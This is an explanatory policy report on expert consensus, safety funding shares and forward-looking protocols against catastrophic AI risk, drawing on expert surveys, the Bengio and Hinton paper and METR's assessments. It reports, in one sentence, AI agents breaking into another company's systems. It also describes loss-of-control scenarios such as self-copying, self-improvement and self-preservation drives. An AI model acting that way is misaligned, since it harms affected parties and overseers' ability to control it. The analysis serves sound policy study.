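# Expert consensus, safety funding shares and forward-looking protocols as policy responses to catastrophic AI risk

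## The three measures and where they come from

Expert consensus, safety funding shares and forward-looking protocols are three policy measures against catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI). Supporters want governments and companies to establish where experts agree about the danger, tie spending on safety research to spending on making AI more capable, and write safety rules that prepare for the next systems instead of reacting to faults in present ones. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a short article in *Science* by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), sets out the ideas behind all three.

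### The basic terms

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or worse. An example would be a pandemic that killed tens of millions of people after an AI system helped a terrorist group make the pathogen. Existential risk is the part of catastrophic risk that means human extinction or the permanent loss of human control, as would happen if AI systems copied themselves onto servers around the world and nobody could ever switch them off again. Bengio and colleagues use a wider term, "extreme" risks, which also includes large-scale social harms. Legislators are still revising the definitions too. Hashim, Irwin and Ford reported in *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026) that Representative Lori Trahan updated her FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, in November 2026 to add a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems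 build their own more powerful successors.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so the list keeps changing. In November 2026 it included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out eight days apart according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). GPT-4, which the *Science* paper used as its example of current technology, dropped off the list long ago.

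Compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train, study and run AI systems. The term covers both a data centre full of AI chips and the share of it that a safety team gets for its experiments. Researchers in a laboratory can use compute, much like money, to express how much they value other resources. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a staff survey in which researchers said how much of their team's compute they would give up to keep their AI coding tools for three months, and the median answer was 30%.

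Capability research is work meant to make AI systems able to do more, such as a new training algorithm that gets the same performance out of fewer chips. Safety research is work meant to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. In interpretability research, for example, researchers try to read what goes on inside a model so that they need not rely on its outward behaviour alone. People dispute where the line between the two lies, partly because some work serves both aims. A model that behaves predictably in unfamiliar situations is both safer and a better product. Bengio and colleagues include that kind of robustness in their list of safety problems, along with the reduction of bias, which someone who cares only about catastrophic risk might leave out. Counting by their list therefore gives a larger figure for safety research than a narrower count would.

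A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. Among other things it contains a capability threshold, meaning a level of dangerous ability at which the policy requires further protection. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises one such threshold, for "dramatically accelerated progress". Anthropic meets it when two conditions hold:

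- The company observes or expects progress in overall capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
- The automation of research by AI plausibly explains the increase, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by then Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

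### A paper timed for two summits

Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, two of the best-known researchers in machine learning, wrote the paper with 23 others. All but one of the 25 list a university affiliation, and four work at Chinese institutions. Most are computer scientists, but the group includes legal scholars, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the psychologist and Nobel laureate Daniel Kahneman, who died before the paper came out in *Science*. A few had ties to industry. Jeff Clune, for instance, advised Google DeepMind, and Anca Dragan joined it after the group finished the manuscript.

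The authors timed both versions of the paper to reach governments before AI safety summits. The preprint came out in October 2023, shortly before the first summit at Bletchley Park in England, and the *Science* version on 20 May 2024, the day before the second opened in Seoul. According to the University of Oxford's press release for the *Science* version, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, they chose the second date because leaders at Bletchley had pledged to govern AI responsibly, and six months later the authors thought that far too little had followed. Philip Torr, one of the authors, wanted governments to move "from vague proposals to concrete commitments". The release also compares the US AI Safety Institute's annual budget at the time, $10 million, with the US Food and Drug Administration's $6.7 billion.

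According to the paper, researchers have warned of extreme risks from AI but do not agree on exactly how those risks arise or how to manage them. It recommends that large technology companies and public funders put at least a third of their AI research and development (R&D) budgets into safety and ethical use. It also argues that governance must be proactive, meaning that regulators identify the risks of next-generation systems and require developers to address those risks before taking dangerous steps.

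The full list of demands is longer:

| Who should act | Demand |
|---|---|
| Large technology companies and public funders | Spend at least one-third of the AI R&D budget on safety and ethical use |
| Leading AI companies, until regulation is complete | Publish if-then commitments: promises to take a stated safety measure if a stated dangerous capability appears |
| Developers of frontier AI | Carry the burden of proof that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits |
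| Regulators | Protect whistleblowers; require incident reports; keep a register of frontier systems; monitor the use of supercomputers; secure on-site access for outside auditors from the start of development; clarify who is liable for harm |
| Governments | Build expert institutions that can act fast; prepare to license or halt the development of exceptionally capable systems, to restrict their autonomy and to require security that withstands state hackers |

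The budget demand covers nine areas of research. Five, including interpretability and robustness, aim to make AI reliably safe. The other four aim to make governance work or to limit the damage when it fails, for example through better tests for dangerous capabilities. The paper's evidence of neglect is an estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications deal with safety. Because the estimate measures publications, it supports the claim that the field does little safety work but doesn't show how much anyone spends.

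The safety funding share and forward-looking protocols come directly from the list of recommendations in an article by Bengio and colleagues. The third measure, expert consensus, is not on that list, but responds to a gap described in the article's abstract, which reports that researchers lack consensus on the risks themselves. Bengio and colleagues call the article a consensus paper, and the University of Oxford says that no group of experts so large and international had previously agreed on priorities for policymakers. That agreement was among 25 people who chose to write together, and it concerned what governments should do. The wider field still disagreed about how the danger arises, so citing the paper as proof that "the experts agree" overstates the extent of the agreement.

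### How far AI had come by late 2026

When the authors wrote, developers were adapting GPT-4, a chatbot model, to browse the web and use software tools. By November 2026, a common yardstick was the time horizon, the length of task a model can finish, measured by how long a person would need. The best-known chart comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated it on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites the news outlet The Information for the main result, that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If the rate holds, the length will grow about tenfold each year.

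Two weeks earlier, METR had released its findings from 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the central estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of the acceleration to the help Anthropic's researchers get from AI, and it rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

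These figures mostly describe well-specified tasks, where a computer can often check the answer. Models do less well when the work calls for judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), though the newest models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. At OpenAI, agents (AI systems that carry out a task over many steps) completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October 2026, up from 23% in March. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI and found that none met its standard for employees. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts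 in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such company data that charts like METR's badly overstate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing.

A working week is more than ten times as long as the tasks that OpenAI's agents complete in about half of their attempts. The two figures come from different tests, so the comparison is rough, but at METR's doubling rate a tenfold gap closes in about a year. If Naam is right that progress on real work is also slower, governments have longer than that.

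### How the measures depend on one another

A legislature is unlikely to make companies test whether their models could help the terrorist group with its pathogen unless a fair number of credible experts agree that the danger is real. Once it decides to act, somebody has to pay researchers to invent a test that works. But the test has no effect until a protocol specifies when the company must run it, which results are too dangerous, and what the company must do if it gets one. Each required test also produces evidence, which can bring experts closer to agreement.

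Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a small circle of safety researchers whose alarm rose sharply in the autumn of 2026, while others continued to dispute many of their premises. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) might have narrowed that dispute, but it reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the assessors found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster, which is a serious concern for safety too, but the redactions leave outsiders to take METR's word for the conclusion. Bengio and colleagues proposed rules that take effect only when AI reaches a stated level of ability, which would partly avoid such disputes because people with very different forecasts can all accept them.

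Money may also fail to produce methods. The *Science* paper acknowledges that it is uncertain whether technical work can solve the main safety problems in time. Growth in safety effort is also hard to interpret. OpenAI reports that the workweeks its researchers devoted to safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any major research area there, and that growth picked up after the Hugging Face incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. The increase is substantial, but it is not a safety share, which is safety research as a fraction of a stated total such as the R&D budget or research compute. It also counts human work at a time when AI agents were doing more and more of the research. If those agents speed up work with checkable answers the most, and safety research depends more heavily on judgment,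 then a dollar spent on safety will buy less progress than a dollar spent on capabilities. One METR result, on test design, points that way.

Protocols also have a weakness, because somebody has to decide whether a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic's threshold for accelerated progress is forward-looking in the way the 2024 paper called for, because the company named the ability in advance and attached protections to it. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic said in an August 2026 risk report that it did not believe its models had reached that point. METR compared the public report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock-market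 listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the unredacted text, thought after reading the published version that Anthropic had already crossed it.

Nobody outside the company could settle the question. Mother Jones notes that evaluators such as METR get only the access that company policy allows. Hashim and colleagues report that later that month California proposed independent monitors for AI laboratories, as well as emergency shutdowns.

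## Finding out what experts believe about the risk

The usual way to find out what experts believe about catastrophic risk from AI is to run a survey. Whoever runs it has to decide who counts as an expert, draw a sample, write the question, deal with the people who don't reply, and summarise the answers. These decisions can move the result a long way. Between 2022 and 2026, several groups who could all reasonably call themselves experts estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction or something comparable. Their median estimates ran from 0.38% to 25%. (The median is the middle answer, with half the group above it and half below.)

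The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the October 2023 round, in which 2,778 of the roughly 20,000 AI researchers they contacted responded. They asked how likely future advances in AI are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which is close to what this report calls existential risk. The median answer was 5%. AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian outlet Portfolio, reports 1,580 usable responses and a median of 10%.

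### Deciding who counts as an expert

Nobody is an expert on extinction by AI in the way that a cardiologist is an expert on heart attacks, because nobody has seen a case. Survey designers therefore have to choose people with related expertise. AI Impacts chooses AI researchers who recently published at one of six leading venues (five conferences and a journal). Designers could also choose skilled forecasters or people who have studied the danger itself.

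The Forecasting Research Institute compared such groups in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. One group consisted of superforecasters, people with an unusually good record at predicting events. Grace and colleagues list the medians. In February 2026, organisers asked a similar question of attendees at the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and existential risk. Of those attendees, 59 agreed to have their answers published.

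| Who answered | When | How many | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | 88 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2022 | 59, including the AI experts | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 2% |
| AI experts | 2022 | Part of the same 59 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| General existential risk experts | 2022 | 15 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 4.75% |
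| Authors at six AI venues | October 2023 | 1,321 | Extinction or disempowerment, no date | 5% |
| Authors at six AI venues | December 2024 | 1,580 in the whole survey | Extinction or disempowerment, no date | 10% |
| Leaders in AI safety and existential risk | February 2026 | 59 | Extinction or disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |

The estimates vary partly because the questions and dates differ. The superforecasters, for instance, estimated extinction alone. But the summit figure would probably be high under any wording, because people who think AI is harmless rarely make a career of preventing it from causing human extinction. The organisers warned of this when they published the results.

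A similar selection effect applies to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts by a group at MIT. All but three of the experts had worked on AI risk for at least two years, and only nine worked at a frontier AI company. Such a panel is well suited to finding out which risks specialists rank highest, but not whether AI researchers in general are worried.

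Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked at the beliefs behind these gaps. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people with machine learning experience, most of them authors at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 replied. Their reactions to nine statements fell into two clusters. People in one cluster regard AI as a tool that humans control, and they tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, and that people overstate the risk of catastrophe. People in the other cluster regard advanced AI as an agent that may escape control, and they expect drives such as self-preservation to emerge without anyone putting them there. When asked whether we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, safety researchers averaged 1.3 and academics 2.9 on a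 scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

The least concerned respondents also knew the least about AI safety concepts. About 63% of the sample had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things along the way, such as staying switched on. (The paper's abstract gives the share who had heard of it as only 21%, which doesn't match the paper's table.) Field concludes that people who want to explain the danger should begin with these concepts. That may be right, but people who think the danger is unreal also have little reason to read about it, so they may know less because they are less concerned. Only about ten of the 111 respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship in Cambridge to which Field belonged.

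### Drawing the sample

Once the designers have a definition, they need a list of names, and every list leaves somebody out. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that AI Impacts had left out the main AI ethics conferences. Researchers who publish there might give more weight to harms such as discrimination.

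A second gap has grown with time. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks its 2024 sample probably has too few people from frontier AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which it takes its names. These are the people who know the most capable systems best. Some have given their own numbers in public, but the numbers are hard to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three of them:

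- Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%.
- Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, puts it at about 50% and gives no date.
- Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years, on the condition that nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown.

The nonprofit Palisade Research filmed interviews with 22 current and former employees of the big AI laboratories, and had released 12 of them when SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* covered the project. We do not know how typical these employees are. Palisade admitted that it had found them through its own contacts, that those who agreed mostly had something to say, and that safety staff were overrepresented.

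*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader survey. The team, at University College London (UCL), collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted AI papers on a preprint server since 2020 and invited a random sample of 99,516 to take part in the summer of 2024. The list included scientists from other fields who only apply AI, and social scientists who study it. The team analysed 4,260 responses. Since 77% of the respondents worked at universities or research organisations, this survey also has relatively few respondents from companies.

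Surveying authors from more venues doesn't always change the results. AI Impacts expanded its survey from two venues in 2022 to six in 2023, and authors from the original two had opinions very similar to those of the full sample.

### Wording the question

AI Impacts tested its own wording by preparing three versions of the extinction question and handing them out at random:

| Version | Answers in 2023 | Share who gave at least 10% |
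|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances | 1,321 | 47% |
| The same, caused by human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 51% |
| The same as the first, within the next 100 years | 655 | 41% |

Loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so the outcome in the second row can't be more likely than the one in the first. Respondents nevertheless gave it higher probabilities, with a median of 10% rather than 5%. People probably take a disaster more seriously when the question names a cause.

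Answers about dates depend even more on how the question is worded. When Grace and colleagues asked in what year there would be a 50% chance of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, the combined answer was 17 years away. When they named the years and asked for the probabilities, the 50% date was 34 years away. When they asked about every occupation instead of every task, the date moved from 2047 to 2116, though a machine that can do all the tasks can presumably do all the jobs.

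The most extreme case comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which asked college graduates to estimate the chance of extinction from AI in two formats. In one, people first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were almost a million times lower than in the other format. If AI researchers react the same way, their median of 5% means very little. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies that someone who believes in a one-in-a-million chance and feels obliged to enter a whole number would type 0 or 1, and that it is hard to see how they would get to 5. She adds that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject, and so have probably met other examples of small risks, give similar or slightly higher numbers, so there is no sign that reflection lowers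 the estimates. Giving half the AI researchers the lightning version would test whether the format affects their answers too.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that many of the survey's questions come from the perspective of people who already believe in existential risk, and that some require respondents to assume that someone will build human-level machines. That assumption is part of one question, about the long-run effects of such machines, but not of the three extinction questions, and the answers to those were similar or higher. AI Impacts also randomised part of the order, so half the respondents considered everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before they read anything about extinction.

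The same article raises the survey's funding as a possible source of bias, since some of AI Impacts' funders belong to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has campaigned on existential risk. Grace replies that funding for such work is easy to find, so there is little reason to please anyone, and that much of it went to paying respondents to make the sample less biased. Neither point rules out an unconscious slant. The better safeguard is that AI Impacts has published its questions and data for others to check.

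The UCL team avoided leading questions by asking "What one thing most worries you about AI?" with a blank box for the answer. Only 3.4% of the 3,718 people who wrote something mentioned existential risk. Malicious use was the most common worry at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Open questions also have a weakness, because somebody has to sort the answers. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% is not the full story, since a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI. Worries about alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) were counted separately. Together with existential risk, these make up to 10.4%, about level with malicious use. The true total may be lower because one answer could go into as many as three categories. Also, not everyone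 who worries about control is thinking of extinction.

The UCL result is compatible with the AI Impacts figures, though the two are often contrasted. Researchers can believe that a catastrophe is possible and still worry more about other harms. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 86% of respondents thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, the highest figure for any of the eleven scenarios, and the median respondent still put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 5%.

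Designers also have to define the outcome. The MIT panel judged 18 out of 24 risks more than 10% likely to cause catastrophe by 2030. But according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the panel's definition of catastrophe included financial losses above $100 billion, which a bad cyberattack could cause without killing anybody. This report uses "catastrophic risk" to mean mass death, which is far more severe. Among the more extreme outcomes, "disempowerment" is also hard to define. At the February 2026 summit, one respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which in that person's view need not make the future bad. Others would not call it disempowerment if AI systems ran the world according to human values.

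### Dealing with people who do not answer

Most people who receive a survey ignore it, and they may think differently from those who reply. Suppose, in round numbers, that AI Impacts invited 20,000 people in 2023, that 2,778 answered, and that half of these, 1,389, put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 5% or more. Nobody knows what the other 17,222 think. If none of them shares that view, the share among everyone invited is

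1,389 / 20,000 ≈ 7%.

If all of them share it, the share is

(1,389 + 17,222) / 20,000 ≈ 93%.

Without further assumptions, the truth could lie anywhere in between.

Only 1,321 of the 2,778 respondents answered the general extinction question. AI Impacts chose them at random, so the share of one half found among them is a good estimate for all respondents, within three percentage points, and the range hardly changes. Counting only actual answers to that question gives a range of 3% to 97%. The question about long-run effects is a better basis because nearly all respondents received it. Of the 2,704 people who answered it, 58% gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome described as "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", and the same calculation gives a range of 8% to 94%.

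These limits allow for the most lopsided non-response imaginable. It helps to ask how different the silent majority would really have to be. In the round-number example, for only a quarter of all 20,000 to hold the view, about 21% of the non-respondents would have to hold it, against 50% of the respondents. That would be a big difference, and AI Impacts has several reasons for thinking it unlikely:

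- The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk.
- Respondents received $50, which gives people without strong opinions a reason to take part.
- About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few people left in protest when they got to extinction.
- Respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%.

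The last point is the best evidence, because it shows that people strongly worried about AI did not produce the median. But it doesn't account for people who stay away because they find the subject silly. Dietterich read the questions and declined to take part. In 2024 AI Impacts let people explain why they had declined, but only twelve did, too few to settle anything. Two of the twelve mentioned the consequences they expected from such research.

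Some differences between respondents and non-respondents can be measured. Women responded at about two-thirds of the average rate in 2023 and expected less extreme outcomes in both directions, but they made up only around a tenth of the people invited. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also responded less often, and they gave higher estimates of the risk, so a representative sample might have produced higher estimates overall. Mitchell ignored her invitation because she generally doesn't reply to strangers who email her asking for more work. She suspected that people who have less email to answer, or who are keen to be heard, are more likely to take part, which would skew the sample towards junior researchers. That would matter little for this question, since Grace and colleagues found that seniority had hardly any effect on the probability respondents gave to extremely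 bad outcomes.

Response rates also depend on what counts as a response. The UCL team reports 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey (7,595 people). Only 5.3% of those invited finished it, and the final analysis includes 4.3% (4,260 people). AI Impacts reports 15% for 2023 and 10% for 2024.

### Reporting the spread as well as the median

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes that answers to the general extinction question in 2023 ranged from 0% to 100%. (The paper also reports how 241 language models answered the same question, but warns that the models probably echo published polls and should not be used as a substitute for experts.) "Experts say 5%" is therefore a bad summary. A report should at least give the share of people above some meaningful levels. For December 2024, with all three versions of the question combined,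 Portfolio reports that 51% answered at least 10% and 26% answered at least 25%. The mean was 18%, well above the median, because a minority gave very high answers.

Concern rose between the two surveys, but much less than the medians suggest. The median doubled from 5% to 10% in fourteen months, while the share of respondents who gave at least 10% rose only from about 47% across the three versions in 2023 to 51%. Because people like round numbers, many answered exactly 5% or 10%, so the median jumps from one to the other when a few respondents move across the middle of the distribution.

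Survey results often reach the public without the details needed to interpret them. IDM reports that the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put the chance of extinction from AI "near 3 per cent", which was the AI experts' median, but omits the superforecasters' figure, which was about eight times lower. The people who run the surveys also make mistakes. The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP, its standing panel of experts on the future of AI, to predict what share of their colleagues would say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly. The average prediction was 23%. The Institute's report first misreported this as a 23% probability of rapid progress, then corrected the text after a critic noticed, as recorded in the discussion under the Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

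### Whether researchers can forecast this at all

O'Donovan and colleagues would object even to a survey with a perfect sample and a neutral question. They think AI Impacts wrongly treats researchers as having privileged access to the future, and that asking for probabilities hides how uncertain researchers are and how much they differ. Dietterich similarly complains that most people who answer these surveys don't analyze the risk carefully and don't have to defend their numbers.

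The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. Insurers can estimate the probability of a house fire from records of past fires, and engineers can use good theory to calculate when a beam will break. Extinction by AI has no past cases to count and no accepted theory to calculate from, so any estimate is a guess. Geoffrey Hinton said in an interview that a 10% chance within a decade is not unreasonable, but he also said that "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

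AI Impacts concedes much of this. Its researchers write that answers vary with the wording of the question and that people who disagree so widely must mostly be wrong, but they give two reasons for asking anyway. First, a survey can disprove the old claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, even if all its estimates are poor. Second, governments have to guess how dangerous a technology is even when they decide to leave it alone. Grace would rather have the open guesses of many informed people than the hidden guesses of whoever is in charge.

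I think both sides are right about different uses of the numbers. Nobody should multiply 5% by eight billion lives in a cost-benefit analysis, since a change of wording alone can double the 5%. The surveys are too imprecise to justify a policy that makes sense at 10% but not at 3%. They are much better evidence of opinion, such as whether concern is confined to a fringe. The complaint that probabilities obscure disagreement is only half right, because AI Impacts publishes the whole distribution of answers, though not the reasoning behind them. Two people who both answer 10% may have entirely different disasters in mind, and the UCL and Field surveys are more informative about that.

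Forecasts can become more trustworthy if some of them can be checked soon. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* explains that the LEAP panel answers new questions every month. Those about 2030 will have answers in a few years. A good record on such questions would be some reason to listen to a panelist about extinction, but not a strong one, because predicting next year's AI systems takes different knowledge from predicting whether AI will cause human extinction.

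### What the surveys jointly support

In 2023, at least 1,500 published AI researchers gave a 5% chance or more to an extremely bad outcome. This count doesn't depend on any assumption about non-respondents, and it is enough to refute the claim that only a few eccentrics are concerned. About half of the field probably holds such a view, but this is less certain because it depends on non-respondents being roughly like respondents.

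Support for more safety research is broader. In the AI Impacts surveys, the share of respondents who wanted society to give it higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 70% in 2023 and 72% in 2024. This is the closest the surveys come to a consensus, and people with very different estimates of the risk share this view. The results don't show how much more research respondents want or who they think should pay for it.

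The surveys do not show that experts consider extinction the main problem with AI, or that they trust the public debate about it. In 2023, 55% of respondents told AI Impacts that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. In the UCL survey, 87% thought the benefits of AI outweigh or balance the risks.

Researchers were also divided on how fast AI should progress. AI Impacts asked in December 2024 which pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, and 34% chose faster, 29% the current pace and 34% slower. Those answers predate the Hugging Face incident by a year and a half, and opinion may have changed since. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a new survey in November in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing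 or stopping the development of frontier AI. But the two surveys asked different questions, so their results don't establish a trend. To establish one, someone would have to ask the same kind of sample the 2024 question again.

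## Building agreement and using it in policy

A survey combines opinions that people formed separately. Experts who want to influence policy usually go further and sign a shared text, such as an open letter, a scientific report or a paper. How useful that text is to a government depends on what the signatories agreed on. They may agree only that a risk deserves attention. It is harder to agree also on which research matters, and harder still to agree on what to do about the risk.

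### From attention to action

People can easily agree that a risk deserves attention, even if they disagree about how likely it is or what form the disaster would take. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% and someone who puts it at 25% can sign the same sentence, because both chances are alarming. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Hinton and Bengio.

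Rivals can often agree on research too, although this is harder because money spent on one topic isn't available for another. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) compares AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which share safety information although they compete for the same customers. An American and a Chinese company would both benefit from a better test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, and neither would lose much by sharing it. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the document, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei. The organisers excluded AI policy research, which probably made agreement easier.

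Agreeing on a measure requires much more than agreeing on the danger, because people also have to share a view of how likely the measure is to work, what it will cost and who should pay, and they have to trust whoever enforces it. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, want governments to develop ways to slow automated AI research, but warn that a badly designed rule could let a government hold back every company except its favourite. Companies also have their own positions to defend. In the summer of 2026 a public letter praised open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Willison (2026) noticed that Anthropic had not signed. Three days later the company published a separate position in which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that people could misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. Soon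 afterwards, however, hundreds of Anthropic's employees signed a joint letter with their competitors about the danger of automated AI research.

Experts do agree on some conditional measures. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal for how AI developers could jointly stop work, cites a survey of 51 experts. In it, 98% agreed that laboratories should test their models for dangerous capabilities, and 93% agreed that they should pause development if they detect "sufficiently dangerous" ones. But respondents did not have to specify which capabilities those are, and disagreement returns when someone has to define the threshold.

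### Who writes the text and what happens to objections

The best-known joint texts on catastrophic risk differ in who may take part and in how they treat people who object.

| Text | Who takes part | Who settles the wording | What happens to objections | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Researchers, company heads and public figures | Center for AI Safety | Critics don't sign | Later open letters built on it |
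| Superintelligence Statement, October 2025 | Anyone | Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit | Critics don't sign | No government had introduced the ban by November 2026 |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | Employees of frontier AI companies | Two nonprofits, with some influence from OpenAI | Critics don't sign; signatories can add a comment | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |
| International AI Safety Report, February 2026 | Researchers from many countries, with the backing of 29 governments | Independent writers under Bengio as chair | The writers describe disputes in the text | The Singapore writers took research proposals from it |
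| Singapore Consensus, 2025 and 2026 | Researchers, company staff and officials at a conference | Lead writers, after several rounds of feedback | Points without broad agreement tend to drop out | The 2026 edition updated the research agenda |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety, since 2023 | Small groups of Chinese and Western scientists | The participants, at each meeting | Participants can decline to sign | More meetings and statements, but no binding agreement |
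| Intelligence explosion paper, September 2026 | 22 authors from universities, think tanks and companies | The authors | The authors hedge their claims | Its effect is still unclear |

The organisers of an open letter can't show how many people refused to sign or why, but a report can include that kind of information. Singer and Munga (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report as the largest global collaboration on AI safety so far. The contributors listed in Chan and colleagues' bibliography include Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who consider estimates of existential risk too unreliable for policy; Stephen Casper, a prominent critic of waiting for more evidence; and Thomas Dietterich, who had refused to answer the AI Impacts survey. They can work together because the report sets out the evidence and leaves the choice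 of policy to governments. The writers can also describe disagreements among experts, as they did in the first edition, where they noted that some experts consider a loss of control implausible and others consider it likely.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the comments that US agencies receive on proposed rules, distinguishes issue advocates from honest brokers. Issue advocates bring evidence that narrows the options to the policy they favour, while honest brokers bring evidence that widens the options and represents diverse views. An open letter is meant to advocate, whereas the International AI Safety Report is much closer to brokering. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025, should be too. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and write annual reports that may inform policy but not prescribe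 it.

The Singapore Consensus started from research proposals in the International AI Safety Report and similar documents. Its writers sent a draft to a steering committee of 14 and to all the participants, and revised it several times in search of "points of broad consensus". The final text doesn't record what the participants disagreed about. The priorities that survived are fairly specific, and include studies of how much a model helps an attacker, and hardware that lets a company or state prove that it is keeping a promise without revealing its secrets. Casper and Mindermann report that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. More agreement about research would not have helped in those cases, because the developers already had the methods and did not use them.

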